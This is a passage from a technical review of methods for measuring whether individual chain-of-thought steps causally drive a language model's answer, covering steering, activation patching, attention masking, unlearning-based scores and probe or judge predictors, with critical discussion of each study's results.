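| ST-ICL | 79% | 496 | 79% | 324 |
| Traces pruned by TTS | 88% | 488 | 87% | 279 |

The paper's table shows that training cut reasoning length on MATH by 33%, from 732 to 488 tokens. The text gives the cut as 66%, which is apparently the share that remained. On GSM8K, the cut was 20%.

Even so, the pruned traces gave the shortest responses and the highest or joint-highest accuracy on both benchmarks. The comparison didn't include a model trained on traces with a random half of the steps removed, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from TTS.

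### Steering a model towards a step

If TTS reflects whether a model uses a step, the model's internal vectors might differ between high- and low-scoring steps. Zhao and colleagues averaged the vectors at the last token of steps with a TTS of at least 0.9 and subtracted the same average for steps with a TTS of zero. Adding the resulting "TrueThinking" direction to the vectors at a step's tokens should make the model use that step more, and subtracting it should make the model use the step less.

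The engagement test starts with cases in which the model answers correctly despite an altered step. If adding the direction makes the answer wrong, the researchers infer that the model has begun to follow the error. The disengagement test starts with cases in which the altered step has misled the model, and checks whether subtracting the direction restores the right answer. They extracted the direction from AMC competition problems and tried it on other problems. On MATH, the share of answers that flipped at the most effective layer was:

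| Model | Engagement: TrueThinking | Engagement: random direction | Disengagement: TrueThinking | Disengagement: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation, Qwen 7B | 49.8% | 2.0% | 69.2% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek distillation, Llama 8B | 14.0% | 5.0% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 59.5% | 21.5% | 56.3% | 44.6% |

The engagement results for Qwen and Nemotron are well above those of a random direction of equal size. The disengagement results are less convincing, because a random disturbance restored the right answer in 30% to 48% of cases. In the engagement test, steering can also make an answer wrong by damaging the model's reasoning in some way specific to this direction. Checking whether the new answer follows from the altered number would help rule that out.

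The experiment also supports measuring steps in both contexts. A direction based only on the intact context flipped 10.0% and 41.6% of answers in two tests on MATH, while one based on the full score flipped 38.0% and 62.5%. Steering towards a step raised the attention it received by an average of 193%, and steering away lowered it by 32%. Changing attention directly at one layer usually flipped fewer answers, so the extra attention may be only part of the direction's effect, or a by-product.

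### Does sufficiency count for a step or against it?

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* combines the same two notions in a way that conflicts with TTS. Its score for a model on a task is

SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share of steps that each let the model reach the answer when it sees only that step. SLRC is based on the idea that in a true chain every step is needed and no single step is enough, so a model that can answer from any one sentence probably didn't need the chain. A checking step that could establish the answer by itself therefore lowers SLRC, but it raises the average TTS.

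| Score | Necessity | Sufficiency | Effect of high sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNS, as Yu and colleagues estimate it | failure rate after replacing the step and rewriting the rest | whether the whole trace gives the right answer | required before any step gets a score |
| TTS | effect of altering the step in the intact context | effect of altering the step in an altered context | raises the score |
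| SLRC | share of single deletions that change the answer | share of single steps that recover the answer | lowers the score |

On GSM8K, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 87.5% and a sufficiency of 1.7%, for an SLRC of 0.86. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 8.8% and a sufficiency of 80.3%, for an SLRC of 0.017. SLRC doesn't subtract how well the model does with no steps. If a model can classify a film review without reasoning, every sentence of its reasoning will appear sufficient, including irrelevant ones. TTS avoids this problem by comparing the original step with an altered one in the same context.

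Kimi-K2.5's results on GSM8K show how hard the sufficiency test is to interpret. The model solved 96% of problems with reasoning and 2% when it had to answer directly, yet a single step was enough to recover the answer 91% of the time. Either almost every sentence contained most of the solution, or the model reasoned from scratch once given a sentence. The paper calls such reasoning "scaffolding", meaning that the model needs to write steps but not those particular ones. If the model did reason from scratch, the 91% mostly measures its ability to solve the problem again, rather than how much the sentence contributed.

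## Interventions on the model's internal computation

When researchers edit a trace, the model can often repair the edit or find the same information in another line. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* that deleting a step from the text does not remove the corresponding knowledge from the model's parameters. If the answer stays the same, the model may still have used that knowledge without reading it from the trace.

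The computation that affects the answer may also happen outside the written step. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) studies prompts that suggest an answer to the model. Its experiments replaced the model's internal vectors with those from a run on a contrasting prompt, either at the question or at filler tokens in the response. Both replacements could shift the output towards the contrasting prompt's output. Replacement at the filler tokens had the larger effect in a small Gemma model, while replacement at the question had the larger effect in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation. A method that scores only the meaningful sentences of a trace would miss such influences.

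Some researchers therefore leave the text alone and change the model's computation.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations, the vectors a model computes for each token at each layer, from one run into another. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the standard version, which uses a clean run that gives the right answer and a run on a corrupted input that gives a wrong one. The researcher replaces one activation in the corrupted run with its counterpart from the clean run. If this restores the right answer, that activation carries information the model needs.

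Patching can also test whether a model can be made to give a specific wrong answer. If activations from a problem whose answer is 7 change the model's answer from 6 to 7, the patch has transferred information and not merely disrupted the model. Tan (2023) applied the same logic to text in *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems*. Tan changed a number in the question or trace, let the model finish, and checked whether it reached the answer that the stated calculation now implied. On 27 school problems, three commercial models did so to "a fairly large extent".

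In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) used patching to test whether models have the answer before they start writing. A typical problem is "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", for which the model writes out that B is 5 and then that A is 6. They first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a value from the activations. For problems of this form, the best probe on Qwen2.5-7B recovered A in 17.9% of cases before the reasoning began and 97.4% once it was under way. For B, the figures were 50.5% and 100%.

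Kudo and colleagues then patched blocks of activations, each covering one equation and four layers, with activations from a different problem. Patching the written reasoning could change the final answer to the other problem's answer, while patching the problem statement had little effect. The answer depended mostly on the latest equation that stated a needed value. They conclude that the model computes the answer as it writes, so the reasoning is faithful in this setting.

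Kudo and colleagues kept the text of the trace fixed when they patched the problem statement, so the experiment measures direct effects and excludes any influence the problem has on what the model writes. They designed the problems to require step-by-step reasoning, and they note that simpler tasks may give different results. An activation contains more than the value of one variable, so a patch replaces other information too.

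Bhupatiraju (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, patched the tokens at which Qwen3-4B states each intermediate step, and counted a success only if the answer changed to the one predicted in advance. At the middle layer with the strongest response, patching succeeded for 76.9% of the stated steps and 11.3% of random positions. Patching the underlying fact in the prompt succeeded 83% of the time, so the written steps accounted for most of the effect that patching could achieve. The 76.9% is a maximum over layers, and patching a less responsive layer would make the same steps look less important.

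### Blocking attention to a sentence

Attention masking removes a sentence from the model's computation but not from the text. Bogdan and colleagues block all attention from later tokens to a chosen sentence, in every head of every layer. They then compare the model's predictions for each later token with its predictions in the normal run. The effect of sentence Sᵢ on a later sentence Sⱼ is

effect(Sᵢ → Sⱼ) = (1/|Sⱼ|) Σₜ log D_KL(pₜ, pₜ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾)

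where t runs over the tokens of Sⱼ, pₜ is the normal distribution for token t, and pₜ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the distribution with Sᵢ blocked. Because the mask applies to all later tokens, a token can't get the blocked content from the vectors of another token that has already read it. It can get it only from later sentences that repeat the content in words. Since those sentences stay as they were, the method aims at direct effects.

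In the problem about the number of binary digits in hexadecimal 66666, masking revealed connections between sentences that were far apart. Sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck its first answer of 20 bits, strongly affected sentence 43, where it notes the conflict with the later answer of 19. Sentence 12 also affected sentence 66, the explanation that leading zeros do not count. Sentence 32, which gives the decimal value, affected the decision to verify that value in sentence 46 and its confirmation in sentence 59. Resampling can detect that an early sentence influences a late one, but it does not distinguish a direct connection from a chain of intermediate sentences.

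Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that masking assumes that token probabilities capture what a sentence means and that blocking attention doesn't make the model behave abnormally. Either assumption could be wrong. A shift in probability between two equally good wordings would register as an effect, and in normal use the model never has to process a text containing a sentence it can't read.

Resampling relies on neither assumption, so the researchers used it as a check. The two measures correlated positively in 19 of 20 traces, with an average rank correlation of .20 (95% confidence interval .12 to .27). For sentences fewer than five places apart, the average was .34 (.27 to .40). Bogdan and colleagues expect closer agreement there because resampling measures total effects, which are more likely to be direct when the sentences are close together. They consider the correlations substantial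 given the noise in resampling. But we can't tell from a correlation of .20 how much of the disagreement comes from noise, from the difference between direct and total effects, or from the assumptions being wrong.

The distance between sentences also affects masking scores. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) notes that nearby sentences give larger KL divergences than distant ones for purely mechanical reasons. It therefore divides each score by the average for pairs the same distance apart, and counts one sentence as dependent on another only if the result is at least 8. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compares masking scores with the relations between steps that appear in the text, such as one step following from another. The two did not align, and distance explained most of the positive correlation between them. If resampled effects also shrink with distance,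 part of the agreement between masking and resampling could be due to distance too.

### Unlearning a step from the parameters

Tutek and colleagues change the model's parameters. Their method, Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps (FUR), starts by having the model answer a multiple-choice question twice, once directly and once after writing a trace. They keep only questions where the two answers agree. For each sentence of the trace, they train a separate copy of the model to make the sentence's content words less probable, given the question and the earlier steps. The training changes only one matrix in each feed-forward layer, where earlier research had found stored facts. A second loss term keeps the copy's predictions close to the original model's on steps from other questions.

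The modified copy then answers the question directly, without a trace. FUR counts a trace as faithful if unlearning any of its steps changes the answer. A step's own score is the drop in the probability of the original answer:

score(sᵢ) = p(y | original model) − p(y | model after unlearning sᵢ)

Across four small models and four datasets, unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of the questions. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, it changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake into the text did. Tutek and colleagues conclude that tests on text may underestimate faithfulness.

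Unlearning lowered the average probability of the target steps by 19% to 72%, depending on the model and dataset. At least 94.8% of answers to other questions from the same dataset stayed the same, and MMLU scores hardly changed. The researchers also used GPT-4o mini to compare traces written before and after unlearning, and it classified 67% to 94% of the pairs as supporting different answers. This last result is less informative than it looks, because the researchers had selected cases where the answer after reasoning had already changed.

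FUR's step scores had a correlation of 0.15 with people's ratings of how well each step supported the answer. The correlation rose to 0.27 when steps whose unlearning made the original answer more probable were excluded. A sentence can support an answer without the model relying on it, so the low correlation is not necessarily a fault in FUR.

FUR tests whether the knowledge in a reasoning step also supports the answer the model gives directly, without a written trace in its context. This is useful for detecting rationalization on questions of fact, but it doesn't measure the effect of the written step itself. FUR also leaves out problems that the model can solve only by writing out its reasoning, because the direct and reasoned answers have to agree.

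More seriously, unlearning can change an answer by accident. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, repeated the experiment with two controls. The model unlearned either an irrelevant sentence of similar length from another trace or the real step with its words shuffled. The table gives the share of questions on which the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 changed its answer.

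| Questions | Real step | Irrelevant sentence | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 40.6% | 22.3% | 27.4% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.1% | 23.9% | 28.9% |
| Sports understanding | 26.9% | 17.0% | 19.3% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 34.4% | 25.3% | 23.1% |
| Average | 36.3% | 22.1% | 24.7% |

In one case, unlearning a sentence about things taking decades to decompose changed the model's answer to a question about which object refracts light. On average, unlearning a real reasoning step changed the answer only 14 percentage points more often than unlearning an irrelevant sentence did. The gap was much smaller in a 70-billion-parameter model.

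Such accidents are compatible with the high stability on other questions, because FUR gives each trace several chances to count as faithful. If unlearning a step has a 4% chance of changing the answer for no relevant reason, and the chances are independent, then 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%, of five-step traces would count as faithful by accident. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that the rates rose with the number of steps, for both the controls and the real steps. Their subtraction is only a rough correction, since a model may still infer the original meaning from shuffled words, and some sentences may disturb the parameters more than others.

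### Interventional step credit

Answering without a trace suits questions of fact better than mathematics, where a step usually builds on earlier results. Li and colleagues therefore adapted FUR so that the model reads the earlier steps before it answers. Their measure, interventional step credit (ISC), scores a step sₙ given its prefix hₙ, which consists of the question and all the steps before sₙ:

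1. Make the original model answer immediately after hₙ, and call its answer aₙ.
2. Train a copy of the model to make sₙ less probable after hₙ.
3. Measure how confident the original and the copy are in aₙ, with hₙ unchanged.

The training minimizes a loss that depends on the probability of the step under the original model, π₀, and under the copy, π:

L = −(2/β) log σ(β log [π₀(sₙ | hₙ) / π(sₙ | hₙ)])

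Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the step becomes less probable but levels off once the probability is very low, so the training updates weaken. As in FUR, another term discourages changes elsewhere. Each step gets its own copy of the model, which is updated five times.

Confidence, written ℓ, is the average log probability of the answer's tokens. ISC is the size of its change:

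cₙ = |ℓ_original(aₙ | hₙ) − ℓ_copy(aₙ | hₙ)|

If the average log probability falls from −0.2 to −1.4, the step's ISC is 1.2. The model writes no new reasoning that could repair the change.

This measurement leaves the step out of the text. Li and colleagues assume that a model that has read hₙ already has some internal prediction of the next step and the reasoning to come, and that its immediate answer may depend on that prediction. Unlearning sₙ is meant to suppress the prediction. ISC can therefore be high for a plan or a preparatory step that hasn't yet improved the answer. But if a step reports the result of a calculation the model can't do in advance, the immediate answer can't depend on that result, and the step may score low even though every later line uses the result.

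The outcome, aₙ, is the answer the model would give at that point. Early in a trace, this may be neither the correct answer nor the model's final answer. ISC also ignores the direction of the change, so a step scores high if unlearning it makes the model more confident.

Li and colleagues compared ISC with two proxies: attention from the final solution to a step, as Nie and colleagues compute it, and step entropy, the summed uncertainty over a step's tokens. They took 50 correct traces from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, removed a growing share of the lowest-scoring steps under each measure, and had the model answer from the rest. They always hid the step that stated the answer. Accuracy generally stayed higher when they used ISC than when they used attention or entropy, particularly when they removed a large share.

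This is one of the few direct comparisons between common proxies and an intervention-based score. It is also less circular than the perturbation curves for AttriCoT, because ISC comes from changing parameters and the test from deleting text. But the sample is so small that, with one answer per trace and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points. The comparison also has no random-deletion baseline and doesn't control for the amount of text removed. The unlearning loss sums the log probabilities of a step's tokens, so long steps might receive stronger updates and higher scores. ISC would then preserve more text than the other methods at the same number of steps, which could explain some of its advantage.

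As in other pruning tests, success shows only that the model can do without the removed steps as a group when it has to answer immediately. It provides little evidence about whether the highest-ranked steps are in the right order. Because all 50 traces were correct, the test also can't show whether ISC finds the steps responsible for a wrong answer.

Li and colleagues ran two further checks on the unlearning. They chose one high-ISC step and one low-ISC step from each of 100 traces, and measured how often the model's answer changed after unlearning, beyond its normal variation. The increase was much larger for high-ISC steps. ISC already measures something close to this, but the result shows that changes in confidence carry over to the answers the model samples. They also tested the model on 25 unrelated problems that the original model had solved in four out of four attempts. Accuracy was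 similar after unlearning high-ISC and low-ISC steps, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain why unlearning high-ISC steps changed more answers.

Neither check rules out local damage. Training the copy to avoid one continuation of hₙ could disturb everything it predicts after hₙ, including the answer, while leaving unrelated problems intact. Applying the controls of Mitsuhashi and colleagues would help detect this, by unlearning an irrelevant or shuffled sentence after the same prefix and measuring how much confidence in aₙ changes.

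ISC is too expensive to compute during training, since every step requires a separate round of unlearning. Li and colleagues scored the steps of 1,000 correct traces per model, labeled the top 40% as important, and trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model to predict the labels. They then used the predictions in training in the same way that Nie and colleagues use attention scores. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

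| | 1.5B model: accuracy | 1.5B model: tokens | 7B model: accuracy | 7B model: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.5% | 7,754 | 69.4% | 6,557 |
| Reward for short, correct traces | 62.2% | 4,046 | 73.7% | 4,233 |
| With attention scores | 61.8% | 3,114 | 73.1% | 2,922 |
| With predicted ISC | 62.9% | 3,319 | 73.9% | 2,491 |

The larger model was slightly more accurate with ISC than with attention scores and used 15% fewer tokens. The smaller model gained about a point in accuracy but used 7% more tokens. The results for the other two methods match those Nie and colleagues reported, so the ISC runs may differ from them in training details as well as in the scores used.

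A more controlled experiment replaced unlearning with text edits like those in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, which slightly change the numbers in a step. Everything else stayed the same, including the share of steps labeled important. Accuracy was similar, but responses were longer, and a combined score for accuracy and brevity was 0.80, compared with 0.90 for unlearning. Unlearning gave a more useful training signal in this experiment, though the text edits came fairly close and required much less computation.

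### Shared concepts and their effects

The distinction between association and effect also applies inside the network. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal concepts active at the position where a model gives its answer, and compares those active when it answers directly with those active when it answers after a trace. It does not study the importance of individual steps.

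To identify concepts, they used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features, drawn from a much larger set. Wang and colleagues treat each feature as a concept. They measured overlap in three ways, including the number of concepts active in both runs divided by the number active in either, and a similarity score that also takes the strength of each concept into account. They then removed the shared concepts from the direct run and measured the drop in the answer's probability:

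Δp = P(answer | original activation) − P(answer | activation without shared concepts)

Overlap was fairly high across five models and four datasets, but it predicted Δp poorly. When overlap, as measured by the similarity score, was above its median, Δp was above its own median 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In early layers, higher overlap sometimes went with lower Δp.

The controls suggest that Δp reflects something specific about the shared concepts, though these concepts may matter largely because they tend to be strongly active. Removing an equal number of random concepts that were active in only one of the runs had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the size of the change. Removing extra concepts along with the shared ones added very little to the effect. But removing the most strongly active concepts, whether shared or not, had a slightly larger effect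 than removing the shared ones.

This is good evidence that similarity between two internal states doesn't measure how much the answer depends on what they share. It doesn't test attention weights or likelihood scores.

### When the intervention changes the result

Causal methods can disagree about the same step. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Schrödinger's CoT*, where they had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers. They used 256 traces in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the trace adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546.

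The first test changed a digit in the text, for example turning "511 + 30" into "611 + 30", and checked whether the model wrote 641 next. On average over five steps, the next result followed the altered number only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum from its reasoning to its answer, it copied an altered sum about half the time.

An unchanged final answer after an edit is weak evidence that the edited step was irrelevant, because the model may have processed the false step and corrected it. Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely after an edit and labeled 60 responses by hand. The model explicitly identified and corrected the error in 73.3% of them and carried it through to the end in only 3.3%. In the rest, it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, either by adding a step that made the altered number fit or by overriding the reasoning.

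For the second addition in the trace, the researchers also patched in the altered number at one layer at a time. The model mostly used the altered number when they patched layers 5 to 19, and mostly gave its original result when they patched earlier or later layers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect the inconsistency and let the model adapt before it uses the number. Late patches may fail simply because the information has already moved to other tokens, as Zhang and colleagues found in their patching experiments.

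To test the idea about adaptation, Kang and colleagues altered the number in the text again but fixed the model's attention weights, using patterns from other addition problems.

| Attention weights | Results that follow the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from other altered traces | 14.7% |
| Fixed to patterns from unaltered traces | 73.3% |

The step looks mostly unused in the first row and mostly used in the last, although both use the same edit to the text. Fixing the attention weights can't by itself explain the difference, because the rate was low when the weights came from altered traces. The edit seems to make the model read from somewhere else, and it could have used the previous line, which still gave the sum as 511.

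The last row is probably closer to how the model uses the step in a normal run, but it combines an altered number with attention weights the model would not have produced for it. The task also used only sums the model may be able to do without writing anything. Most of the other steps showed a weaker pattern. The result is still a reason to distrust low scores from text edits, including small numerical changes.

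Tutek and colleagues think that text-based tests underestimate faithfulness, while Bhupatiraju finds that they overestimate it, especially on easy examples. Their rates are not comparable because FUR, Tutek and colleagues' method, counts a whole trace as faithful if unlearning any one step changes the answer, whereas Bhupatiraju scores each step separately and requires a particular new answer.

The layer also matters when researchers block attention. *METER* (2026) tested how Qwen3-4B uses evidence from a passage to choose between answer options. Blocking attention from the options to the evidence in the first 24 layers lowered accuracy on one task from 82.7% to 57.9%, while blocking it in all the later layers changed nothing. A researcher who had blocked only the later layers would have concluded that the model didn't need the evidence. The experiment concerns evidence in a prompt, not reasoning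 steps.

Internal interventions are also the only option when a model reasons without text. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied small models trained to replace written steps with six internal vectors, each feeding into the next. They set one vector at a time to zero and let the model continue. For several models, this changed roughly 10% to 20% of answers or more on school mathematics problems, but mostly less than 10% on commonsense questions. Zeroing the middle vectors often had the largest effect.

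They also made the models answer after only some of the vectors. Correct answers to commonsense questions usually appeared within the first few vectors, while the share of mathematics problems solved often kept rising up to the sixth. A problem counts as solved from its first correct answer onwards, so lucky guesses raise the share solved, as they do in truncation tests on written traces.

In models that wrote their reasoning, replacing the internal state at one step with zeros mainly affected the next step. In models that reasoned without text, the effect often skipped several steps and reached a late one directly. Assuming that each step depends mainly on the previous one may therefore be reasonable for some written traces but misleading for hidden reasoning. The exact rates depend on using zeros as the replacement, since a vector of zeros may be as unnatural for these models as a missing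 sentence is for a model that reads text.

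## Predicting important steps from text or activations

Most causal tests need many rollouts or a separately trained copy of the model for every step. Recognizing the important steps from their text, or from activations the model has already computed, would take much less compute. People who read traces, and developers who have language models grade them, already assume the text is enough.

To test whether important steps can be predicted from text or activations, researchers run a causal or removal test on a set of traces and label each step by the result. They then check whether a person, a language model or a probe trained on the activations can pick out the important steps without seeing the labels. A low score may mean that the predictor is poor or that the test measures something different from what the predictor detects.

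### Human readers

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested 80 people on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solving 15 school mathematics problems. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later target sentence. They counted the deleted sentence as a cause if the rewritten target had a clearly different meaning. Each of 50 questions showed a target and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which was a cause. Each question also showed the start of the rewritten target as a hint.

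Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and nobody scored above 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed, the shared answer was right 40% of the time. Neither a scientific education nor experience with AI made a significant difference.

These labels measure how removing a sentence changes what the model writes next. In one question, the target was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the options included a sentence stating that length and the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The second was correct because without it the model began a different sentence. The model could do without the sentence stating the length because the problem also gives the length. A reader who looks for the source of the information will therefore choose wrongly. This may be why participants scored only 21% on Qwen's traces, which is below chance,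 and 38% on DeepSeek's.

Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning text should not be taken at face value. Their experiment supports this when the question is what makes a model write a particular sentence next. It is weak evidence about whether people can find the steps that determine an answer, since a different next sentence may still lead to the same answer.

### Language models as judges and critics

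Du and colleagues used resampling to label which steps were consequential for the model's own final answer, then tested whether predictors could find those steps. They made up 1.8% of steps in the main set of traces, which came from Qwen3-1.7B in ordinary mode.

The researchers tested four language models as judges, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Each judge received the question, the correct answer, the whole response and one step, and estimated how much the step had changed the probability of the response's final answer. The researchers also fine-tuned the same four models as critics, using the rollout estimates as training data. They tested the judges and critics on held-out data from the five problem collections used for training (in-distribution) and on a sixth collection, AMC 23.

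Accuracy is a poor measure when few steps are consequential. If 18 of 1,000 steps are consequential, a predictor that calls every step unimportant is right 98.2% of the time. Du and colleagues therefore rank the steps by predicted importance and measure precision, the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and recall, the share of consequential steps that are flagged. If the top 20 steps are flagged and include 9 of the 18, precision is 45% and recall is 50%. Flagging more steps usually raises recall and lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.018 for a random one.

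Even a perfect predictor would score below 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and contain errors. The researchers estimated this noise ceiling at about 0.6 by splitting the rollouts in half and measuring how well estimates from one half predicted labels from the other. A predictor based on the true effects could score higher, because the estimates used only 25 rollouts per position.

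The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, reached 0.065 on in-distribution problems, about a ninth of the ceiling, and 0.080 on AMC 23, about a sixth. Larger judges did better, but only when asked directly for the change in probability. When the researchers asked for the probability at each position and subtracted one from the other, judges of every size were close to chance.

Fine-tuning helped much more on responses that ended in a wrong answer than on correct ones. The precision figures cover the 0.5% of steps that the stronger critics ranked highest on in-distribution problems.

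| Response | Area, critics | Area, ceiling | Precision, critics | Precision, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.28–0.30 | about 0.6 | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Correct | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 | 8–16% | 72% |

For incorrect responses, a critic's few most confident choices were about as reliable as the labels allow, but when it selected 2% of steps, its precision had already fallen to about half that ceiling.

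### Why correct responses are harder

Du and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may be spurious. In incorrect responses, the step that states the final answer is often consequential, and it is easy to recognize. The critics are also given the correct answer, so they can detect when a step states a different one. The gap may also arise because obvious mistakes are easier to spot than the idea that solves a problem.

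A second set of results weakens the explanation based on mistakes. When the labels measured changes in the probability of a correct answer, critics did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones, relative to chance. A mistake should lower that probability, so if mistakes were easy to spot, the critics should have kept their advantage on incorrect responses. This comparison is only suggestive, because these labels were rarer and the critics predicted them poorly overall, with areas between 0.028 and 0.092.

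The researchers also suggest that the text contains little usable information about importance, noting that larger critics were hardly better than the smallest one. But for the labels based on correctness, the area rose from 0.028 for the smallest critic to 0.092 for the 27-billion-parameter one, so a better critic might still find more.

Strictly speaking, the text must contain the information, because the model continues from the text alone, and the text and the model's parameters together determine the probability of every answer. Without running the rollouts, the critics failed to estimate these probabilities. A step's effect depends on what this model would have written otherwise, which a reader has to guess. For example, a sign error matters little if the model nearly always corrects it two lines later.

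The labels also leave out some important steps. Du and colleagues discarded about 2,500 jumps in probability that were large enough to qualify but that they couldn't attribute to a single step. A critic that flagged the right step for one of these jumps would therefore be marked wrong.

The gap between correct and incorrect responses also appeared with traces from Qwen3-8B. In thinking mode, where consequential steps were rarer, the critics' areas were 0.037 to 0.066, with a ceiling of about 0.3. These figures can't be compared directly with those in the table, because the area depends on how common consequential steps are.

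### Searching for a small sufficient set

Nikankin and colleagues instead label steps by removal, through their search for small sufficient sets. They used five reasoning models on two collections of mathematics problems, HARP and MATH-500. A set of steps T has to pass two tests. Sufficiency is the share of five forced answers that are correct when the model reads only T. Attainability measures how natural the remaining text is for the model, given the problem x:

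attainability(T) = 1 − [PPL(T | x) − PPL(full trace | x)] / [PPL(direct answer | x) − PPL(full trace | x)]

PPL is perplexity, and the direct answer is the correct result stated immediately after the problem. Attainability is 1 if T has the same perplexity as the full trace and 0 if it has the same perplexity as the direct answer. For example, if the full trace has a perplexity of 1.5, the direct answer 11.5 and T 3, attainability is 1 − (3 − 1.5)/(11.5 − 1.5) = 0.85. Both scores must be at least 0.8.

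After removing the steps that reveal the answer, the researchers cut each trace at the earliest point where it passed both tests. The resulting prefixes contained 34% to 64% of the steps on average, depending on the model and dataset. Many traces dropped out because they were no longer sufficient without the removed steps. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation on HARP, 938 of 2,808 remained. The results therefore apply to traces that remained sufficient without steps that reveal the answer.

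Testing every subset of steps would take far too long, so the search is greedy:

1. Start from the last step of the prefix. Add the earlier steps that influence it most, then the steps that most influence those, and so on. If the resulting set fails either test, lower the bar for inclusion and repeat.
2. Rank the steps in this set by their average influence on later steps.
3. Remove the lowest-ranked step, and put it back if the set then fails either test. Continue until no remaining step can be removed.

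Influence here is a gradient that measures how strongly the probabilities of a later step's tokens respond to small changes in an earlier step's input vectors. The researchers compared this with two other ways of choosing steps. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the text, lists the steps that don't contribute and ranks the rest. In the other, the search skips the initial selection and tries to remove every step, in random order. The table gives the average size of the final set as a percentage of the prefix, so lower is better.

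| Dataset and ranking | GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 14B | OLMo-3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP: random | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 24.1 |
| HARP: LLM judge | 31.7 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 35.3 |
| HARP: gradients | 23.0 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| MATH-500: random | 33.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
| MATH-500: LLM judge | 42.5 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 34.1 |
| MATH-500: gradients | 30.8 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 18.0 |

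Gradients gave the smallest sets in nine of the ten cases, but their advantage over random order in those nine was modest, at 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points. In the tenth case, OLMo-3 on HARP, random removal did better. Nikankin and colleagues overlook this case when they write that the gradient method consistently finds the smallest sets. Gradients also save time, because the initial selection leaves fewer removals to test.

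The judge did worse than random order in all ten cases, but it may still have understood the mathematics. The prompt asked which steps contribute to the answer, and a calculation contributes if later lines use its result, even when the model could easily redo it. A judge that keeps all such calculations will keep more than the model needs. The judge's initial selection may also leave text that barely passes the tests, so few further removals succeed.

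### Probes on the activations

The search also provides labels for a prediction experiment. Nikankin and colleagues call a step removable if the initial selection by gradients left it out, and important if it is in the final set. They don't label steps that were selected initially but are not in the final set. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on HARP, about half the steps in the prefix are unlabeled, so the probe only has to distinguish the clearest cases.

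For each labeled step, the researchers averaged the activations at every layer over the step's tokens and trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the label from all layers. With equal numbers of removable and important steps, guessing would be right half the time. The probe reached at least 80% accuracy for every model and dataset, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the full trace, reached at most 60%. Some pairs of steps suggest why the words alone are a poor guide. For example, "Let's analyze" was removable in one trace, while "Let's compute vectors" was important in another.

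This comparison favors the probe, which learned from labeled examples while the judge had none. The researchers also trained classifiers on text, which are a fairer comparison. The strongest, a fine-tuned version of the small language model ModernBERT, did better when it was given the preceding steps but still trailed the probe. The probe also needed context, and its accuracy fell by 8 to 25 percentage points when the model read each step by itself.

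Activations are computed from the text, although the probe's advantage is often described as a difference between the two. Nikankin and colleagues also gave traces written by one model to another and trained probes on the second model's activations. These probes predicted the first model's labels about as well as probes trained on its own activations. A model that only reads the trace therefore represents what the probe needs, so the probe's success is weak evidence that the writing model's activations contain special information about its own reasoning. The result suggests instead that the information is in the text and that a language model's activations make it easier to extract.

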